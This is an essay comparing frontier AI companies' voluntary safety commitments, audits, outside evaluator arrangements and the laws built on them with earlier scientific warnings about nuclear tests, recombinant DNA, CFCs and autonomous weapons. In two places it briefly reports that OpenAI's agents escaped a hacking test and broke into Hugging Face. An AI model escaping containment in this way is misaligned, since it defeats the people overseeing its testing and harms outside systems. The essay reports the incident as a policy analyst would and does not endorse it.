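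Companies can also report on how they apply the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct by answering a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers. The OECD's September 2025 analysis compared how companies manage risk but did not grade them. The Future of Life Institute uses the G7 process only to check whether a company submitted a report, so a company can get credit regardless of what it reported.

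| Audit | What it covers | Who judges | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | White House commitments, 16 companies | The researchers | Companies' public documents to the end of 2024 | Average 53%, range 13% to 83% |
| *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* | Seoul promise to publish a framework, 20 companies | Anyone can check | Whether a framework exists | 12 of 20 had published one |
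| Stelling and colleagues | Content of 12 frameworks | Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit | The frameworks | Median about 18% |
| Future of Life Institute | General safety practices, 9 companies | Seven outside experts | Public information and a survey, to 3 June 2026 | C+ to F |
| OECD analysis | Reports under the G7 code | OECD staff | Companies' own answers | No grades |

### Disclosure is easier to score than safety

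All these audits depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. A company with excellent but undisclosed security fails an indicator that a company with mediocre security may pass by publishing a detailed web page. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are true.

Using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, the Index's reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its wide range of tests and its work with outside testers. Less than six weeks after that date, OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. The grade may have been fair, because a company can test its models for many dangers and still fail to contain the models during a test. However, a government official who read the grade as a measure of how safely OpenAI ran its tests would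 have been misled.

Secrecy is sometimes justified. Wang and colleagues accept that a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights would help thieves, but they point out that each of their security indicators was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger. Auditors could solve more of the problem by inspecting the companies and reporting their conclusions without the sensitive details.

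### The promise to stop

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of this kind. The company promised not to train or release more dangerous models until it had stronger safeguards. It has since revised the policy several times, and some revisions removed promises before they came due.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth AI safety level, ASL-4, by the time its models reached ASL-3. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy then in force lacked the full definition Anthropic had promised. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy set out capability thresholds for ASL-4, but these lacked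 the detailed warning signs it had originally promised. Checking Anthropic only against its current policy would not have revealed this discrepancy.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it removed its unconditional promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company reasoned that if only careful developers stopped, less careful ones would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe.

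Many of the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" five months later made a similar argument, and it may well be right. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise and gained a reputation for caution. The Seoul commitment not to develop a model whose risks exceed the threshold also has no exception for competition, so the change is hard to reconcile with it. Anthropic could reply that companies set their own thresholds, and that a risk may be tolerable if a rival would otherwise create a greater one. If so, a company can avoid the Seoul limit whenever it wants by changing what it counts as tolerable.

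Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the Index reviewers' finding that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or eliminated their commitments to pause. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had recently endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped together under verifiable terms. Neither company had explained what would trigger such a pause or who would decide when it ended.

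After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work without waiting for anyone else. Both did more than they had recently promised, which weakens the claim that competition prevents a company from stopping alone. But they paused in response to accidents, and they chose for themselves what to stop and when to resume. The threat of lawsuits and official investigations may explain the pauses just as well as a norm does. The original promise would be better tested if a company stopped because its own evaluations predicted a danger, before anything had gone wrong.

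### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a board committee and work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that Trump had praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled he would leave companies to manage themselves.

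The accord has no means of enforcement. It also has no arrangement for monitoring whether companies keep their promises, a flaw that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments. If the researchers applied their method to the new text, they would have to decide how much access an auditor needs, who should pay for the audit and whether the findings must be public. A company could hire a friendly consultancy to examine one narrow question, keep the report secret and still claim to have complied.

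The two companies that have gone furthest in keeping their promises were already under pressure to do so. Their chief executives, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators employee-like access more than two weeks before the accord.

### What outside evaluators may publish

Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having their own employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

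Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI told Reuters that it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether major removals had taken place.

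The conflict is difficult to avoid because the same fact can matter to both a competitor and a risk assessor. For example, knowing how much computing power a company uses for training helps a rival work out how to catch up and helps an evaluator estimate how quickly dangerous capabilities might arrive.

On 15 October Anthropic announced its first detailed terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The team did not get access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR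 may criticise these redactions publicly without revealing what they cover.

Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic has created three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in that tier when it reviewed the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's offer to METR is therefore close to what Amodei promised, but its offer to SecureBio is not.

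METR soon had a chance to test its publication rights. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reported that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted material could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this material had more than one plausible interpretation.

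Anthropic kept its promise about METR's conclusions, and METR could tell readers what kinds of evidence were missing. This was better than an audit of public documents because METR's staff had seen the evidence themselves. But readers have to trust METR's interpretation, and the evidence could support a different one. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's conclusions without making any secrets public.

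OpenAI moved more slowly. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire for what it called a first phase of embedded evaluations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered all four good choices and thought the agreements plausibly met the White House accord, but argued that they fell short of Altman's September pledge because the evaluators did not get employee-level access. OpenAI cited the accord, the weaker of the two promises, as the commitment it was fulfilling.

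A dispute over firings had already raised doubts about OpenAI's openness. In October it fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI denied this and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. The public evidence does not show who is right. But Balesni reported that former colleagues were afraid to speak, the problem that signatories of the Right to Warn letter had asked companies to solve in 2024. Evaluators with an office inside the company will learn less if staff are afraid to talk.

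Evaluators' independence also depends on money. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, though the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company they do other significant business with. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but its managers still have a reason not to offend a partner. Non-profits such as METR avoid this conflict if they raise their own funds, but relying on those funds limits how many companies they can examine.

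Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the arrangements might achieve little if assessors lacked access or resources, or if companies gave the assessors' findings little weight. The last condition is the hardest to verify. A company could give METR everything it asked for, publish an alarming report and continue training the model.

### Which promises became law

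Some of the voluntary promises have become legal duties. The clearest cases are in the European Union and a few American states.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties closely resemble what companies promised in Seoul. The EU's code of practice explains how companies can meet the Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that do not sign must still obey the Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

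Europe has therefore turned a non-binding norm into law, but it is too early to tell whether the law has changed conduct. Mistral, the leading European developer, received the lowest grade in the Index. However, the reviewers collected their evidence two months before the Commission could impose fines, and Mistral did not answer the survey, so its grade is better evidence about its transparency than about whether the Act works.

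The American state laws have a narrower aim. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Such frameworks were voluntary in 2023, but under SB 53 a company can be fined for ignoring its own. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the Future of Life Institute also lists an Illinois law, SB 315.

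These laws require companies to publish a framework, as they had promised, but do much less to bind them to their promise to stop. Each company still writes its own framework and chooses most of the thresholds. Under California's law, a developer that weakens its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the state cannot reject the change.

When the US government wanted to stop Anthropic's Fable 5 quickly in June 2026, it used an older kind of law. The Commerce Department based its order on an export-control directive, not on any promise Anthropic had made in its safety policy, in Seoul or to the White House.

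## Earlier warnings by scientists and what came of them

Scientists have often warned governments about technologies they or their colleagues had made possible. When governments acted, they usually agreed to less than the scientists had asked for, and they limited activities they could observe or industry could replace. Judging by this record, an agreement on frontier AI is possible but difficult, mainly because outsiders can't easily see what a developer does with its computers.

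### Nuclear weapons

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto that he and ten scientists, including Albert Einstein, had signed. They warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. They asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully and scientists to meet and assess the danger. Twenty-two scientists did so in July 1957 in Pugwash, Canada, and the Pugwash conferences became one of the few places where Soviet and Western scientists regularly discussed arms control.

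The Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955 urged governments to give up war, but they did not. In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. This was closer to what the chemist Linus Pauling had called for in 1958, when he gave the UN a petition to end testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

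Some of the scientists' influence can be traced. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested using sealed automatic stations, or "black boxes", to detect underground nuclear explosions. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, took up the idea in a letter to John F. Kennedy that December. But the two governments still could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year, so they left underground tests out of the 1963 test ban treaty.

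Historians differ on what mattered most. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) stresses contacts between Soviet and Western scientists, while Lawrence Wittner's *Resisting the Bomb* (1997) gives more weight to public protest. A visible cause of the protest was fallout from an American test in 1954, which sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of them. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 also frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev.

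The treaty reduced fallout but did not slow the arms race. France and China refused to sign, the other powers tested underground, and the world's stock of warheads roughly doubled by 1986.

### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974, eleven American molecular biologists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying new genes might spread antibiotic resistance or cancer. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment and asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the work, to write guidelines.

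As far as anyone knows, researchers complied with the pause, which lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments judged riskier. The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, just under two years after the letter, the fastest of the four cases.

The biologists also regulated themselves because they feared that politicians would otherwise do it for them. Susan Wright's history *Molecular Politics* (1994) argues that they kept control by treating the matter as a technical question of laboratory safety. The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT anyway, and Congress considered several bills but passed none.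 The NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years, as experiments suggested that the risks were smaller than feared.

### The ozone layer

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published their warning in *Nature* in June 1974. They had calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them down and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone protects people from ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. The two chemists soon called publicly for an end to CFC emissions.

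Manufacturers disputed the theory, but the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In September 1987, thirteen years after the paper, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The parties later agreed to phase out these CFCs completely, and every UN member has joined the treaty.

The Antarctic ozone hole, which British scientists reported in 1985, probably helped bring about the Montreal Protocol by making the public more receptive to limits on CFCs. Many people credit it with the agreement, but Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* that the negotiators never discussed Antarctica, because nobody had yet proved what caused the hole. Business interests mattered too. American manufacturers expected stricter rules at home and preferred limits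 that also bound their foreign competitors. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, endorsed international limits in 1986 and could hope to sell the replacements.

### Autonomous weapons

In July 2015 more than a thousand AI researchers signed the fourth warning, an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They feared a global arms race in weapons cheap enough for terrorists and dictators to buy. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who now disagree about the risk of extinction.

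An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without anyone approving the strike, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explained. Many military drones are not autonomous weapons, because a remote pilot chooses their targets. Governments are arguing over whether to add specific bans and limits to the laws of war, which already apply to autonomous weapons.

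Diplomacy on autonomous weapons began before the researchers' letter. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in 2012, and governments began discussing the weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The letter gave the campaign for a ban more scientific authority.

After ten years of talks, supporters turned to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In November 2023 one of its committees adopted the first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The full Assembly passed another in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, as Klare reported in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, and set up informal talks in New York.

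Support has hardly changed since, but the opposition has become more powerful. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the 2024 resolution, while China, India and Israel abstained, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). In December 2025 the United States and Israel voted against a new resolution, which passed 164 to 6, with China abstaining again, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. These votes are evidence that most states want rules, but the resolutions only encourage talks and are not binding.

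Decisions under the weapons convention require the agreement of all 128 parties. In early September 2026 they accepted an expert text that could serve as the basis for a treaty. The director of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The two countries' delegations spent about 15 hours on amendments and succeeded in removing a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*.

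The parties met again in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the text. Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The talks ran past 4 a.m. on the 21st. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that the parties gave experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

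Russia was the most obstructive country, but not the only one. According to RBC-Ukraine, diplomats told The Guardian that the Russian delegation had deliberately delayed the talks while the Americans looked for a statement everyone could accept. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. China, which had abstained in the General Assembly, was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were ready to support one. Some delegates thought existing law was enough. That view is reasonable if commanders can reliably predict what their weapons will attack, but the International Committee of the Red Cross doubts that they can.

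Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty could still negotiate one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Governments that wanted to ban landmines did this in 1996 and had a treaty within about fourteen months, though the United States, Russia and China never joined it. An autonomous weapons treaty without those three countries would leave out some of the main producers.

### Five conditions for agreement

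| Question | Nuclear tests | Recombinant DNA | CFCs | Autonomous weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did experts agree? | On the bomb's power, less on fallout | On caution, not on the size of the risk | Not at first; mostly by 1987 | AI researchers largely did; military experts less so | On taking the risk seriously, not on its size or the remedy |
| Was harm visible? | Yes | No | An ozone hole from 1985 | Yes, but the role of autonomy is often unclear | Incidents, no catastrophe |
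| Were substitutes available? | Underground tests | Weakened bacteria and secure laboratories | For most uses | Remotely piloted weapons, which enemies can jam | For many uses, but not for being ahead |
| Could others check compliance? | In the atmosphere, yes | Partly, through research grants | Yes | Hardly | Partly, and only with access |
| How few had to agree? | Three governments | Mainly one funding agency and its scientists | A few dozen governments and a handful of large companies | 128 governments, each with a veto | Two governments and about ten companies |

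AI researchers' estimates of the risk differ enormously, but disagreement among experts has not always prevented action. In 1963, Edward Teller, who helped develop the hydrogen bomb, urged the US Senate to reject the nuclear test ban treaty, but senators approved it. In 1974, molecular biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments before anyone had measured the danger. Both measures, though, required fairly little sacrifice. A long pause in AI development would require much more, so governments are likely to demand stronger evidence first.

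The break-in at Hugging Face was visible, but it killed nobody, and researchers dispute its significance. The ozone hole was more convincing because scientists could measure it repeatedly and, within about two years, show that chlorine from CFCs had caused it. Visible harm does not guarantee a treaty, however. Drone strikes caused more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026, according to a UN report cited in Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). That figure includes semi-autonomous and other drones, so a government that opposes new rules can argue that autonomy was not to blame.

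**Substitutes.** A hospital or bank could often use an older, well-tested model instead of the newest one. Companies could one day adopt the safer kind of AI that Bengio's LawZero hopes to build. But the leading companies and governments want to be ahead of their rivals, and no substitute gives them that lead. The nuclear powers could accept the test ban because underground tests let them keep improving their weapons. With autonomous weapons, armies are in a position more like that of the AI companies. Mother Jones reported that many drones in Ukraine steer themselves for the last 500 metres. A remotely piloted drone is a poor substitute when the enemy jams its signal.

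Few countries and companies can build frontier models at present, which gives negotiations on AI an advantage over the talks on autonomous weapons. This advantage may not last, because a model that needs a huge data centre this year may need a much smaller one in a few years, as chips and training methods improve. Downloadable models also increase the number of people who would have to comply. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol had more governments to persuade, but CFC factories were not becoming cheaper and easier to hide every year.

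### How far the nuclear analogy goes

According to The Straits Times, Bengio has called AI "an international challenge, a bit like nuclear weapons", and told AFP that the world needs guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls. The comparison fits the scale of the danger he fears and the rivalry between two leading powers, but it is weaker on verification.

| What an inspector might monitor | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
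|---|---|---|
| Key material | Enriched uranium and plutonium, which inspectors can weigh and seal | Advanced chips, which they could count, though smugglers can move them |
| Facilities | Enrichment plants and reactors | Large data centres, which need a lot of power and cooling |
| Dangerous activity | Explosions, which sensors can detect from abroad | Training runs, which from outside look much like ordinary computing |
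| Finished product | Warheads, which are easy to hide but hard to make | Model weights, which anyone with access can copy |

Monitors of an AI treaty could find most of the largest data centres, but they would need access to the machines to learn what was running on them. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could then compare the snapshots with the developer's account of the training run. This might work for very large runs, but it would do little to control better training methods, which a researcher can invent without unusual equipment and explain in an email.

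The negotiators of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned only the nuclear tests they could detect from a distance. A similar AI agreement would cover only training runs above some amount of computing power. Its coverage would shrink as developers learned to train equally capable models with less of it, unless governments kept lowering the threshold. Nuclear weapons differ because every design still requires enriched uranium or plutonium.

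Roussel and colleagues point out that losing control of superintelligence would harm the developer as well as its rival, unlike traditional threats such as nuclear weapons. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason to stop. Nuclear tests are a partial exception because their fallout also landed on the testing countries' own citizens, which may be one reason why the nuclear powers gave up atmospheric tests but kept their bombs. The nuclear analogy is therefore most encouraging for AI risks that developers cannot keep away from themselves, and least so for military advantage.

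Nuclear diplomacy also gives reason for caution about broad UN rules. In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France were among those against. A year earlier, under Joe Biden, the United States had agreed on a similar principle with China. The change of president may explain the American vote, but Britain and France had no similar change of direction, so nuclear powers may dislike taking instructions on this subject from the Assembly.

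### Who controls the research

AI researchers have often cited the 1975 conference, and in 2017 they met at Asilomar to draw up their own principles. The story appeals to them because a small group of experts saw a danger, paused their work, agreed on rules and resumed without waiting for a treaty.

They could do this because they largely controlled the work. Most of the people who could join DNA from different species worked at universities or public institutes, and a laboratory that broke the guidelines risked losing its grants. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, Berg recalled that most of the scientists of 1975 could speak freely because they worked in public institutions, and he doubted that the method would work as well in fields where many researchers worked for companies.

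Recombinant DNA research was already becoming commercial. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, two months before the NIH published its guidelines. The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, so companies could choose whether to follow them. If Genentech had existed in 1974, with investors and several competitors, Boyer might have found the letter much harder to sign.

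Researchers at the leading AI companies can warn the public, but executives and investors decide what to train. The 2023 pause letter called for a stop similar in length to the biologists' pause, and no laboratory complied. Its request was also much broader, since Berg's group had asked biologists to halt only two kinds of experiment.

Company researchers still have some power because they are hard to replace. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, but other companies took on the work, and Google dropped the promise in February 2025. Staff can change what one employer does, at least for a time, but to repeat what the biologists did in 1974, they would have to persuade all the leading companies at once. Many of those who signed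 "Pacing the Frontier" hope governments will help them do that.

### Forgotten warnings and false alarms

Four famous cases cannot show how often warnings succeed. People remember the manifesto and the ozone hole partly because governments eventually acted. They are less likely to remember a 1925 conference where Alice Hamilton and Yandell Henderson, two American experts on industrial poisons, opposed the sale of leaded petrol as a danger to public health. American regulators did not begin phasing out leaded petrol until the 1970s, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021.

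False alarms are also easy to miss. For a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged cases of regulators acting against a danger that turned out not to exist, and concluded that only four fit that description. But because they looked for mistaken regulation, their list would have left out any mistaken warning that every government ignored.

In February 1976 a young soldier died at Fort Dix, New Jersey, from a swine flu virus that scientists thought resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Leading experts advised President Gerald Ford to vaccinate the whole US population. More than 40 million people had been vaccinated by December, when officials suspended the programme because the vaccine appeared to cause a rare paralysing illness in roughly one person in 100,000. The virus never spread widely beyond the base.

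Several of these experts were among the most respected in their field, and the outcome does not prove that they were wrong to worry. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the US government in 1978, reported that experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic at between about 2% and 20%, which was high enough to justify preparing for one. They mainly criticized officials for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to use it, without settling what evidence would make them hold back. Officials could have stockpiled the vaccine and waited for a second outbreak. "Pacing the Frontier" avoids that mistake by asking for the means to slow AI development before anyone decides to use them, but there is still no agreement on what evidence would justify using them.
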